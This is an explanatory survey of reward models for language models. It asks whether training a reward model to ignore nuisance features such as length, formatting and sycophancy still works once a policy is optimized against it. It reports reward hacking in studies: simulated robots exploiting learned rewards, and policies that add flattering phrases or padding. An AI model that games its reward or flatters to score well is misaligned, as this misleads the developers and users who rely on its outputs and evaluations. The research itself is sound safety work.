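# Do reward model invariances survive optimization by the policy?

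## What is a reward model invariance, and how does a policy search against it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score for how good the answer is. Developers train reward models on judgements from people or another AI system, because no formula can check a quality like helpfulness. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the scores are used to train language models, rerank and filter answers, and evaluate finished systems.

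A reward model picks up accidental patterns in its training data. If annotators mostly chose the longer of two answers, the model may reward length itself. Length, bullet points, bold type and a flattering tone are examples of nuisance features, which are properties of an answer that should not by themselves change its score. Researchers have found ways to train reward models so that such features don't affect the score, and this property is called an invariance. They usually train and test it on a fixed collection of answers. But the policy, the language model that developers optimize against the score, writes new answers, and training keeps shifting them toward higher scores. Whether the invariance still holds on these new answers depends on how the reward model scores them and how the policy searches for higher scores.

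### From preference pairs to a score

The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. They then have this model write two answers to each prompt, ask people which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model further so that its answers score highly under the reward model. In this last phase, the language model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt, and the model it starts from is called the reference policy. The reward model often starts as another copy of the fine-tuned model, with an extra layer on top that outputs a number.

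An AI judge can replace the human judges. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mathematics stays the same, but the score then reflects the AI judge's blind spots.

Fitting scores to choices takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

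Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which comes to minimizing the average, over all pairs in the dataset, of

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

A pair that the network ranks correctly by 3 points adds 0.05 to this loss, while the same pair ranked incorrectly by 3 points adds 3.05. The loss has no term for why one answer won. The absolute level of the score also means nothing, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model as a measuring device.

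### From a score to a policy

If developers simply maximized the score, the policy could drift anywhere. So the usual objective also charges for distance from the reference policy:

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the policy than under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets how much is subtracted from the reward per nat. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the answers it saw in training, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

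This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it takes too much computation because it sums over every possible answer, so in practice reinforcement learning only approaches this policy. The formula is still the best guide to what the search does. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels Z(x) and shows that optimization multiplies the odds between the two answers by exp(score difference / β). At β = 1, a lead of half a point multiplies the odds by about 1.6. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 148. A small error in the score can therefore change the policy a great deal. The size of the scores also matters, not just their order, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers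 identically can therefore produce different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

There is a simpler way to search, which leaves the language model alone. In best-of-n sampling one draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the top one. To see how far this moves the output, give every possible answer a rank u in the order of scores, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random draw has a uniformly distributed rank. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), so the answers at the very top become up to n times as probable as before. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the KL divergence:

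log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 256, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives a KL divergence of about 4.55 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, so the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to exact when each answer is so improbable that n draws rarely contain the same one twice, which is a fair assumption for long free-form answers but not for yes-or-no questions.

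Best-of-n moves away from the initial policy slowly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) went as far as n = 60,000 and reached a KL divergence of only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each step starts from the policy produced by the previous step. Gao and colleagues also caution against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, since it increases so differently in each.

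### What it means to ignore a feature

Consider the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean", an example from Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*. One answer reads "Dolphin and shark." Another gives the same two names as bullet points in bold type. A reward model is invariant to formatting if it gives both answers the same score, and does so for every such pair. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, write the condition as

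r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′

where z and z′ are settings of the nuisance feature (plain, bulleted) and T(z) is the prompt and answer as they would have been at that setting. Suppose the plain answer scores 1.2 and the bulleted one 1.9. Invariance then fails by 0.7 points. At β = 0.1 optimization multiplies the odds of bullets over plain text by e^7, about 1,100, and the reader learns nothing more about the ocean.

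T(z) is awkward to construct because someone has to write the answer that would have existed. This is fairly easy for formatting. *DynaCF* (2026) normalizes headings, lists, emphasis and spacing, then discards any rewrite that shares too few words with the original or, in some domains, fails to preserve its numbers. Length is harder because nobody can cut a 100-word answer to 50 words and be sure that only the length has changed.

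Because of this difficulty, the causal method in *Beyond Reward Hacking* trains for a weaker condition than invariance, which is that long and short answers have the same overall distribution of scores. Every invariant reward model meets this condition, but so do some that aren't invariant. For example, suppose bullets raise the score from 0 to 1 on cooking questions and lower it from 1 to 0 on maths questions, with equal numbers of each. Bulleted and plain answers then have the same score distribution, even though adding bullets changes the score on every question. A policy optimized against this reward model would use bullets for cooking questions and avoid them for maths questions.

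Invariance is also useless by itself, because a reward model that gave every answer a zero would satisfy the equation. The model must still score "Dolphin and eagle" lower than "Dolphin and shark" in either format. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) therefore pairs invariance to spurious attributes with sensitivity to the ones that affect quality.

Lamparth and colleagues define a nuisance, or spurious feature, relative to an audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and answers used to test the reward model. A feature is spurious on that distribution if the expected true reward does not vary with it once the prompt and the other listed features are fixed. The same feature can therefore be spurious on one set of answers and useful on another. For example, bullet points add nothing to a list of two animals but a good deal to a twelve-step recipe.

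### Why the labels leave the score open

Many different reward models fit the same preference data, and some of the differences between them are harmless. For example, adding 5 points to the reward of every answer to one prompt and 2 points to every answer to another doesn't change the reward gaps between answers to the same prompt, so the Bradley-Terry probabilities stay the same. The optimal policy doesn't change either, because the added constant cancels against the normalizer Z(x).

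Theorists also use "invariance" for a transformation of the reward *function* that leaves something else unchanged, such as the optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies these transformations. The classic example is potential shaping (Ng and colleagues, 1999). In a task with many steps, it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is a function of the state and γ is the discount rate, and the best policy remains the best. When each prompt gets a single answer, shaping reduces to adding the per-prompt constant described above. Invariance to formatting instead means that one reward function gives the same score when only an answer's formatting changes. Training a reward model to ignore formatting is meant to change the optimal policy, and in general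 it does, because it alters the score differences between answers.

The harmful ambiguity in the reward comes from the data's limited coverage. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons over every possible behaviour, with Bradley-Terry noise, would determine the reward almost completely. Real datasets contain only a tiny selection of answers, and *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the reward "underdetermined" beyond that selection. More labels on similar answers do not help separate the effects of two features that always occur together in them.

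In the maths problems of RewardBench, a widely used test set for reward models, every correct answer presents the final result in a box, and every incorrect one presents it under a heading. A reward model could therefore get a perfect score on these problems by looking for the box instead of checking the mathematics, and the test would not detect this. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, ranking accuracy could drop from above 95% to 73%. So the reward models had relied on the format to some extent, presumably because their training data followed similar conventions.

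The consequences for a policy are clearest in older work on simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions on 52,326 preference pairs. One task was to feed a patient with a spoon. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the signed and absolute distances to the mouth were closely correlated in the data. The learned reward used the signed distance, so it favored a spoon behind the patient's head over one in the mouth. It still ranked 97.6% of held-out pairs correctly. The robot that optimized this reward succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot that optimized the true reward, yet the learned reward gave the worse robot more than twice the score. These are small simulated tasks with a few numerical features, so the percentages do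 not carry over to language models, but the same failure can occur whenever two features coincide in the training data and later diverge.

Where the preference data don't determine a reward model's scores, the base model it was trained from does, to a surprising degree. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) discusses two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but from different base models. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference between the two families reappeared and persisted.

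### A search that needs no intent

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a learning system as having "an adversarial relationship with its reward function". The word suggests a schemer, but the formula for the optimal policy is enough. Write the score as true quality plus an error, r = q + e. The formula becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(q/β) · exp(e/β)

An answer becomes more probable if it is good and also if the reward model overrates it, and the expression does not separate these two effects. Overrating affects the output more than underrating does, because the policy produces overrated answers more often and underrated ones only rarely.

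The same thing happens in best-of-n, although the policy does not change. If one answer in a hundred has some quirk that the reward model overrates, a batch of 256 has a 92% chance of containing at least one such answer, which is selected if it outscores the rest. Gao and colleagues work out the mildest case, in which the error is pure noise, independent of quality. If error and quality are both normally distributed with equal spread, quality rises by half a point for each extra point of score. Overoptimization, in which quality falls as the score rises, requires errors with more structure than this noise has.

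Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example of such structure. Length may track quality within the training data but not at lengths beyond those in the data. Or informative answers may tend to be long, so that padding an answer raises its score without adding information. Gao and colleagues reserve the term "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates its reward model, and they thought their own models were too weak to do this. Those were GPT-3-era models, so that judgement is weak evidence about current ones. But an invariance can fail even without such manipulation.

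*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that an agent can only give its reward model inputs that it can bring about by acting in its environment. A robot, for example, must actually get the spoon behind the head. This constraint is weaker for a language model that answers a single prompt, because the answer is both the action and the input to the reward model. The remaining constraint on the search is how improbable an answer was under the reference policy, together with the penalty coefficient β.

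### What could survive

Optimization replaces the audit distribution with a policy-induced distribution, which consists of the answers that the optimized policy writes. Saying that an invariance "survived" this change can mean three things.

The claim that an invariance survives optimization can mean that the score still does not change when only the formatting of the policy's new answers changes. To test this, one reformats those answers and scores them again. The claim can also be about how much of the feature the policy produces, here the number of bullets in its answers, which one can count without a reward model. Or it can be about true quality, which requires human judges or, in an experiment, a gold reward, a better measure that stands in for them. Lamparth and colleagues track the last two separately. They compare a policy optimized on the original reward with one optimized on the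 corrected reward, so that they attribute to the correction only what it changed.

One of these properties can easily hold while another fails. Suppose the score is exactly invariant to formatting on every possible answer. By the odds rule, optimization then leaves the odds between the plain and bulleted versions of the same content unchanged from the reference policy. But the number of bullets can still rise. If step-by-step explanations score higher, and the reference policy tends to write them as lists, the optimized policy will produce more lists even though the invariance holds. The count can also stay flat when the invariance is broken, for instance because the reference policy already put bullets in every answer, or because developers penalize bullets separately. And quality can fall while the score doesn't depend on bullets and their number holds steady, if the reward model overrates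 something that nobody thought to measure, such as a confident tone.

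## How are reward models trained to ignore nuisance features?

A reward model can lower its Bradley-Terry loss by using any feature that predicts the recorded choices, even if the feature has nothing to do with quality. To make the model invariant to a nuisance feature, researchers either add pairs in which the feature doesn't predict the choice or penalize the model for depending on it. Adding more ordinary preference pairs doesn't help, and a simple model shows why.

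### How a nuisance feature gets its weight

The model comes from *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026), which studies direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the preference pairs. It scores an answer as β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) and puts this score into the Bradley-Terry loss. Moya and colleagues assume that the score is a weighted sum of features, so their analysis also applies to a reward model with a linear score.

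Take accuracy as the only quality feature and length as the only nuisance feature. For each pair, let c be the winner's accuracy minus the loser's, and s the winner's length minus the loser's. As long as score differences stay small, training gives length a weight proportional to

E[c²] · E[s] − E[c·s] · E[c]

where E is the average over all pairs. The first product is positive if winners tend to be longer. The second subtracts what the correlation between length and accuracy already explains. If annotators judge by accuracy alone and follow the Bradley-Terry model, the two products cancel, because longer answers then win only as often as their accuracy predicts. Length keeps a weight if annotators like long answers for their own sake. It also keeps one if the model measures accuracy with error, because the noise inflates E[c²] and length becomes a useful second clue.

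These averages are taken over the whole population of pairs, so a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same unwanted weight. When Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulated pairs and then reversed the correlation, its accuracy stayed near 25% no matter how much data they added.

### Pairs labelled as ties

Their remedy is to add ties, meaning pairs of answers with equal quality but different nuisance features. A coin flip decides which answer counts as the winner. If d is the difference between the two scores, a tie adds on average

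−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)] = log(2 cosh(d/2))

to the loss. The loss on an ordinary pair keeps falling as the winner's lead grows. The tie loss has its minimum, log 2 or about 0.69, at d = 0 and rises on both sides. For the plain and bulleted answers about ocean animals, which scored 1.2 and 1.9, it is 0.75. Its slope is ½ tanh(d/2), so each training step moves the two scores toward each other, and the steps shrink to nothing as the gap closes.

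The ordinary pairs still favor the nuisance feature, so its weight shrinks but doesn't reach zero. Suppose a quarter of the training pairs are ties, and the nuisance differences in them have five times the variance of those in the ordinary pairs. The weight in the linear model then falls to at most 37.5% of its old value.

In one test, a language model had to choose the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which was better, but irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size were correlated with quality in the training data. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92.25% of the time on hotels like those in the training data and 64.20% when that correlation was reversed. With ties in the training data, the figures were 92.40% and 86.70%.

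Some ties reduce a model's reliance on nuisance features much more than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (October 2026) point out that a tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same score. One of their selection rules runs a model trained on the ordinary pairs over a pool of ties and keeps those with the largest score gaps. A second rule, which takes more compute, estimates how much each tie would reduce reliance on the nuisance features, and it correctly identified some ties that increase it. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model and another version of the hotel task, the 500 ties with the largest gaps gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, the safe answer was always the right choice, but it usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. The gain there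 was smaller, 68.4% compared with 59.3%.

Using ties requires only answers of equal quality, so in principle nobody has to identify the nuisance feature. In both papers' language-model experiments, however, the researchers knew the nuisance features and used them to build the ties. They describe building ties reliably at scale as an open problem. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) finds ties automatically by checking whether two answers agree on the facts. It also cautions that balancing a feature between winners and losers does not remove the part of the feature's weight that comes from its correlation with quality.

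Ties are also no better than the judgement of quality behind them, as a commenter concedes in a reply on the LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*. If developers can only check whether an answer looks good on careful inspection, ties can remove the influence of features that fool a quick reader but not of those that fool a careful one.

### Ties from mismatched prompts

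*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), short for robust reward model, matches answers with prompts they do not belong to, which produces ties without anyone having to judge quality. The method targets what Liu and colleagues call context-free artifacts, such as length and bold type, which are visible in an answer without reading the prompt. If 80% of winning answers are longer than the losing ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. Both answers are useless under an unrelated prompt, so a model that still prefers the longer one must be relying on something other than the prompt.

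For each prompt, the method combines the prompt's own two answers with four answers from two other randomly drawn examples in the dataset. These six answers make fifteen pairs. The original pair keeps its label. In eight pairs, only one answer belongs to the prompt, and the method labels it the winner. In the remaining six, neither answer belongs to the prompt, and the method labels the pair a tie.

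Suppose bold type appears in 60% of the original winners and 40% of the original losers. In the eight mixed pairs, the prompt's own winner and loser each beat the same four off-topic answers. Bold type therefore appears in 50% of both the winning and the losing answers, and the reward model has to use the prompt to tell them apart.

Most of the new pairs are easy, so Liu and colleagues kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. For ties, this means keeping pairs with large score gaps, as in the 2026 work. The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The paper includes a proposition that no effect of the artifact remains after this training. The proof uses independence conditions that hold in the added pairs, but the original pairs are still in the training set with their old correlation, so the method mostly dilutes the bias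 rather than removing it.

Mismatched prompts also cannot expose a nuisance feature that depends on the prompt, such as agreement with a user's mistaken opinion, because a different prompt doesn't contain that opinion.

### Adding pairs that differ in quality

The reward model must still score *dolphin and eagle* below *dolphin and shark*, and training on ties alone doesn't ensure this. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, therefore adds pairs of answers that differ in a quality that matters for the prompt, such as accuracy or conciseness. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first lists these qualities. It then rewrites the answers one quality at a time, making the preferred answer worse and the rejected answer better. Crome pairs each rewrite with its original and labels the better version as preferred.

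A rewrite that improves accuracy often makes an answer longer too, so these pairs could introduce a length bias of their own. Crome counters this by using them again, along with the original pairs, under an irrelevant question and with a tie label. One example puts two versions of an answer about the Renaissance comedy *The Chances* under a question about the serial communication standards RS232 and RS485. The complete loss is

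−Σ log σ(r_winner − r_loser) + λ Σ log(2 cosh((r₁ − r₂)/2))

The first sum runs over the original pairs and the quality pairs, the second over the ties, and the experiments use λ = 1. (The printed equation has a minus sign before λ, which would drive tied scores apart. The text around it asks for the opposite.)

Crome needs no list of nuisance features, but it relies on a language model to list the right qualities. Accuracy on the RewardBench test set was 87.84% with Gemini and 85.15% with the weaker Gemma 3 27B.

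The June 2025 version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* compares other ways of making ties, such as paraphrasing an answer or rewriting the losing answer until its content matches the winning answer's. Both depend on a language model changing an answer's style without changing its quality. Ties made with irrelevant questions avoid that problem and gave the best RewardBench accuracy, although the content-matched ties did better on rewritten test questions. The same version proves, for an idealized model, that the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of nuisance features. The proof assumes that changing a quality never changes a nuisance feature, but making an answer more accurate can also change its length.

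### Penalties on a named feature

If developers know which feature they want the reward model to ignore, they can penalize dependence on it directly. Wang and colleagues require long and short answers to have the same distribution of scores, which is weaker than invariance, as the cooking and maths example showed. They sort the answers into bins by length and compare every two bins using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Its square is

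E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are scores from one bin, b and b′ are scores from the other, and k is a similarity function that is 1 for identical scores and falls toward 0 as their difference grows. The result is positive when scores within a bin are more alike than scores across bins. With the usual Gaussian k, the result is zero only if the two bins have identical score distributions. The training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus λ times the sum of these discrepancies over all pairs of bins.

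This penalty can remove real differences in quality from the scores. If long answers are better more often, a reward model that gives long and short answers the same distribution of scores must misjudge some of them. Wang and colleagues therefore also test a conditional version, which compares the scores of long and short answers separately among winners and among losers. Long answers can then score higher on average if more of them are winners.

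A penalty can also apply to the reward model's representation of an answer. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) starts from group-invariant kernels. A kernel measures how similar two answers are. It becomes invariant when averaged over all transformations of both answers, such as making them longer or more flattering, so that transforming an answer no longer changes the measured similarity. The theory treats these transformations as a mathematical group, like the rotations of a sphere. Edits to text don't behave like rotations, and nobody could compute the average over all of them.

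The method that Ye and colleagues actually train, called PRISM, therefore measures chosen features instead. Code counts characters and the variety of words, and GPT-4o rates properties such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. The loss is

−log σ(r_winner − r_loser − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ corr(r, f)²

K is near 1 if the two answers have similar nuisance features and near 0 if those features differ. Subtracting it means the chosen answer must lead by more when the nuisance features cannot explain the choice. But λ₁ never exceeds 0.1 in training, so the extra lead is at most a tenth of a point, and the second term probably has the larger effect. That term penalizes the correlation between the score and each feature f within a batch of answers.

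Zero correlation is a weaker condition than equal distributions. A score that rises with length up to 300 words and falls afterwards can be uncorrelated with length and still favor 300-word answers. The GPT-4o ratings also cover creativity and helpfulness, which are part of an answer's quality, so the penalty may remove some of the reward for it.

### Results on fixed test sets

Each item in RewardBench has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, averaged over four categories. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B with and without their extra pairs. Adding the pairs raised accuracy from 80.61% to 84.15%. The largest gain was in Chat Hard, from 51.54% to 65.57%, but Reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. They suggest that context-free artifacts matter less in maths and code. Another possibility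 is that the model trained without the extra pairs relied partly on the format cue in RewardBench's maths problems, and the model trained with them relied on it less.

Some reward models read both answers together and predict which is better, while others score each answer separately, as reinforcement learning usually requires. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* tests both kinds on RewardBench, using the same Gemma base and training every method on the UltraFeedback dataset. When the model reads both answers together, Crome reaches 87.84% accuracy, against 82.54% for RRM and 81.22% for ordinary training. With separate scores, Crome's lead is smaller, at 85.46% against 83.46% for RRM and 79.14% for ordinary training. Much of that lead over RRM comes from the Safety category, where Crome is ahead by almost 11 points, while it is 3 points behind on Chat Hard. RewardBench accuracy depends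 on both sensitivity to quality and indifference to nuisance features, so these figures alone do not measure invariance.

One subset of the test measures this more directly. It contains 761 pairs in which the correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. Crome ranks 83.24% of these pairs correctly, compared with 67.74% for RRM and 63.54% for the ordinary model.

The reWordBench test of Wu and colleagues is aimed more directly at invariance. It rewrites RewardBench items in ways that should not change which answer is better, for example by paraphrasing them, altering punctuation or adding irrelevant code. The Crome experiments use a reproduction of it with 23 kinds of rewrite, because the original had not been released. Average accuracy was as follows:

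| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.61% | 59.97% | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.53% | 64.68% | 17.9 |
| Crome | 87.84% | 73.07% | 14.8 |

All three models lose a lot of accuracy when only irrelevant features change. Crome is 8.4 points ahead of RRM on the rewrites, but it was already 5.3 points ahead on the original items, so only about 3 points of its lead come from greater stability.

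The gains are also very uneven. Crome beats RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of rewrite, but four of them account for almost three quarters of its total advantage. It leads by 24.5 points when the two maths formats are swapped and by between 28 and 51 points on three jailbreak rewrites. It trails by 31.1 points when the rewrite appends code.

PRISM reached 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a reward model with the same Llama 3 8B base and ordinary training. On another test set, RM-Bench, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Yet it ranked only 46.9% of the pairs at the hardest level correctly, below the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that some feature still biased its scores, perhaps one that Ye and colleagues did not measure.

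### What happened when a policy used the scores

Each group that trained a separate reward model also used it to improve a policy, but most of this optimization was weak. For best-of-n, the bound from the previous section gives the largest possible KL divergence.

| Method | Must someone name the nuisance feature? | Strongest search in the authors' tests |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | No, but it must be visible without the prompt | Best-of-64 (at most 3.2 nats) and DPO |
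| Crome | No, but a language model must name the qualities | Best-of-32 (at most 2.5 nats) and DPO |
| Tie training | Not in principle, but the experiments did | DPO, with no separate reward model |
| MMD penalty | Yes | Reinforcement learning |
| PRISM | Yes | Best-of-8 (at most 1.2 nats) and DPO |

Gao and colleagues used best-of-n to reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the starting model, far beyond any of the best-of-n tests here. DPO can move the policy further, but the reward model plays a limited role in it. Liu and colleagues drew five answers per prompt from the starting model, used the reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained the policy on those pairs. The reward model never scored the trained policy's own answers, so the policy could not find and exploit the reward model's errors on new kinds of answers.

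Within these limits, RRM did well. Liu and colleagues measured length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended prompts with an AI judge. With best-of-64, the win rate was 62.82% using RRM and 40.52% using the ordinary reward model. The answers RRM chose averaged 1,770 characters at both n = 8 and n = 64, so having more candidates did not make them longer. With DPO, the win rate was 52.49% using RRM and 33.46% using the ordinary reward model, and the answers averaged 1,723 and 2,416 characters. Leaving out RRM's tie-labelled pairs barely changed the DPO results, giving a win rate of 51.73% and an average length of 1,722 characters. Most of the effect must therefore have come from the mixed pairs, in which an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one.

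RRM did not shorten answers in the Crome experiments. The policy trained with RRM averaged 3,774 characters per answer, slightly more than the 3,572 with the ordinary reward model, while the policy trained with Crome averaged 3,445. Only ODIN, a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, made answers much shorter, at 1,866 characters. RRM's length-adjusted win rate was still higher than the ordinary model's, 56.2% against 52.4%, and Crome's was 59.9%. The two studies used the same Gemma policy but different preference data for the reward model, which may explain why RRM shortened answers in only one of them.

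Crome's advantage over RRM in best-of-n selection grew with n. At n = 4, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice in 28% of cases and RRM's in 14%. At n = 32, it preferred Crome's in 45% and RRM's in 22%. The rest were ties.

Only Wang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning in which the reward model scored the policy's new answers as the policy changed. They trained a Llama 3 8B model with proximal policy optimization (PPO). To test sycophancy, they put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the winning answer in 80% of training pairs and at the start of the losing answer in the other 20%. After two epochs of PPO with the ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of test prompts. This share was 62.64% with the MMD penalty and 19.78% with its conditional version.

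The drop is large, but the measure may exaggerate it. A policy that used the phrase in 97% of its answers to every prompt would use it in all 50 answers for only about 22% of prompts. The conditional penalty could therefore have left the phrase in most answers.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular topic, such as food. On restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty cut the bias and raised accuracy above 97%. On film reviews it also cut the bias, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic fell from 72–76% to 56–61%. Random guessing between the two labels would score about 50% and show little bias toward any topic, so the drop in bias may partly reflect the drop in accuracy.

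### Which variations the training covers

Using the slope of the tie loss, Moya and colleagues derive that, in the linear model, a tie directly changes only the weights of features in which its two answers differ. If both answers use the same confident tone, the tie does not directly change the weight on tone. That weight can still shift as training refits the ordinary pairs, but it will not necessarily shrink. The MMD and PRISM penalties are similarly limited, because they act only on the measured features and only over the values that occur in the training answers.

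Features in a neural network share parameters, so correcting the response to one can change the response to others. Crome's results on reWordBench are evidence of this, since it did better than RRM on most of the rewrites without training on any of them. Its 31-point deficit on appended code shows that this spillover is unreliable. The experiments establish indifference only to the kinds of variation in the training pairs. Those pairs consist of existing answers and edited versions of them, and an optimized policy can produce answers unlike either.

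## What happens to a reward model's accuracy as a policy is optimized against it?

Developers usually freeze a reward model before they optimize a policy against it. Its accuracy on held-out pairs therefore stays the same, and any loss of accuracy occurs on the policy's new answers. To measure that loss, researchers need a second measure of quality that the policy isn't optimizing. Simulated robot tasks have one, because their true reward is written in code.

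### Early evidence from simulated robots

The robot that moved its spoon behind the patient's head still fed the patient 60% of the time, the mildest of the three main failures that Tien and colleagues reported. In a second task, reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, the learned reward ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly, but the arm trained on it reached the target in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. In a third task, scratching an itch, the learned reward had a test accuracy of 92.8%, but training on it gave a success rate of 1%, compared with 97% for the true reward.

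The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. In the test pairs, the learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. But fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. The bonus hardly mattered on that data because no arm spun very fast. Optimization pushed the speed far beyond that range, until the bonus outweighed everything else. The spinning arm scored 45.0 on the learned reward, while the successful arm scored 3.4.

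Rotation speed is a nuisance feature in this task, which Tien and colleagues call a distractor. When they removed the distractors from the reward model's input, the reaching arm did much better, and its performance fell almost in proportion to the number they left in. Removing them didn't help the feeding robot, whose reward model scored the spoon's position incorrectly, a feature that did matter.

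A reward model can become more accurate on its training distribution but less accurate on the policy's. Tien and colleagues measured how far a small and a large reward network were from the true reward, using a distance that is 0 when two rewards are equivalent. The large network was closer than the small one on data like the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but farther away on the situations that the optimized policies produced (0.707 against 0.598). Noise in the preference labels had a similar effect.

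For a simulated runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, however, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one when it was trained on at least 7,140 pairs.

### A gold reward for language models

Nobody can write the true reward for a chatbot's answer in code, and having people judge every answer throughout training is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

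Gold reward first rose and then fell, while proxy reward kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves describe the gold reward well:

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The starting policy's average is set to zero, and a and b are constants that differ between the two methods. The first term is what optimization would gain if the proxy stayed as informative as it was at the start, and the second is the growing loss from the proxy's errors. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, so quality declines more gradually. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up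 to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and the scores on single prompts are much less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, and both scores were fairly high.

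Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. As their size increased, b fell smoothly for both methods, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly depended on size. These results seem to conflict with the robot result, in which the larger network generalized worse. One likely reason is that Tien and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on a few dozen numbers per situation, whereas a larger language model also has more knowledge from pretraining.

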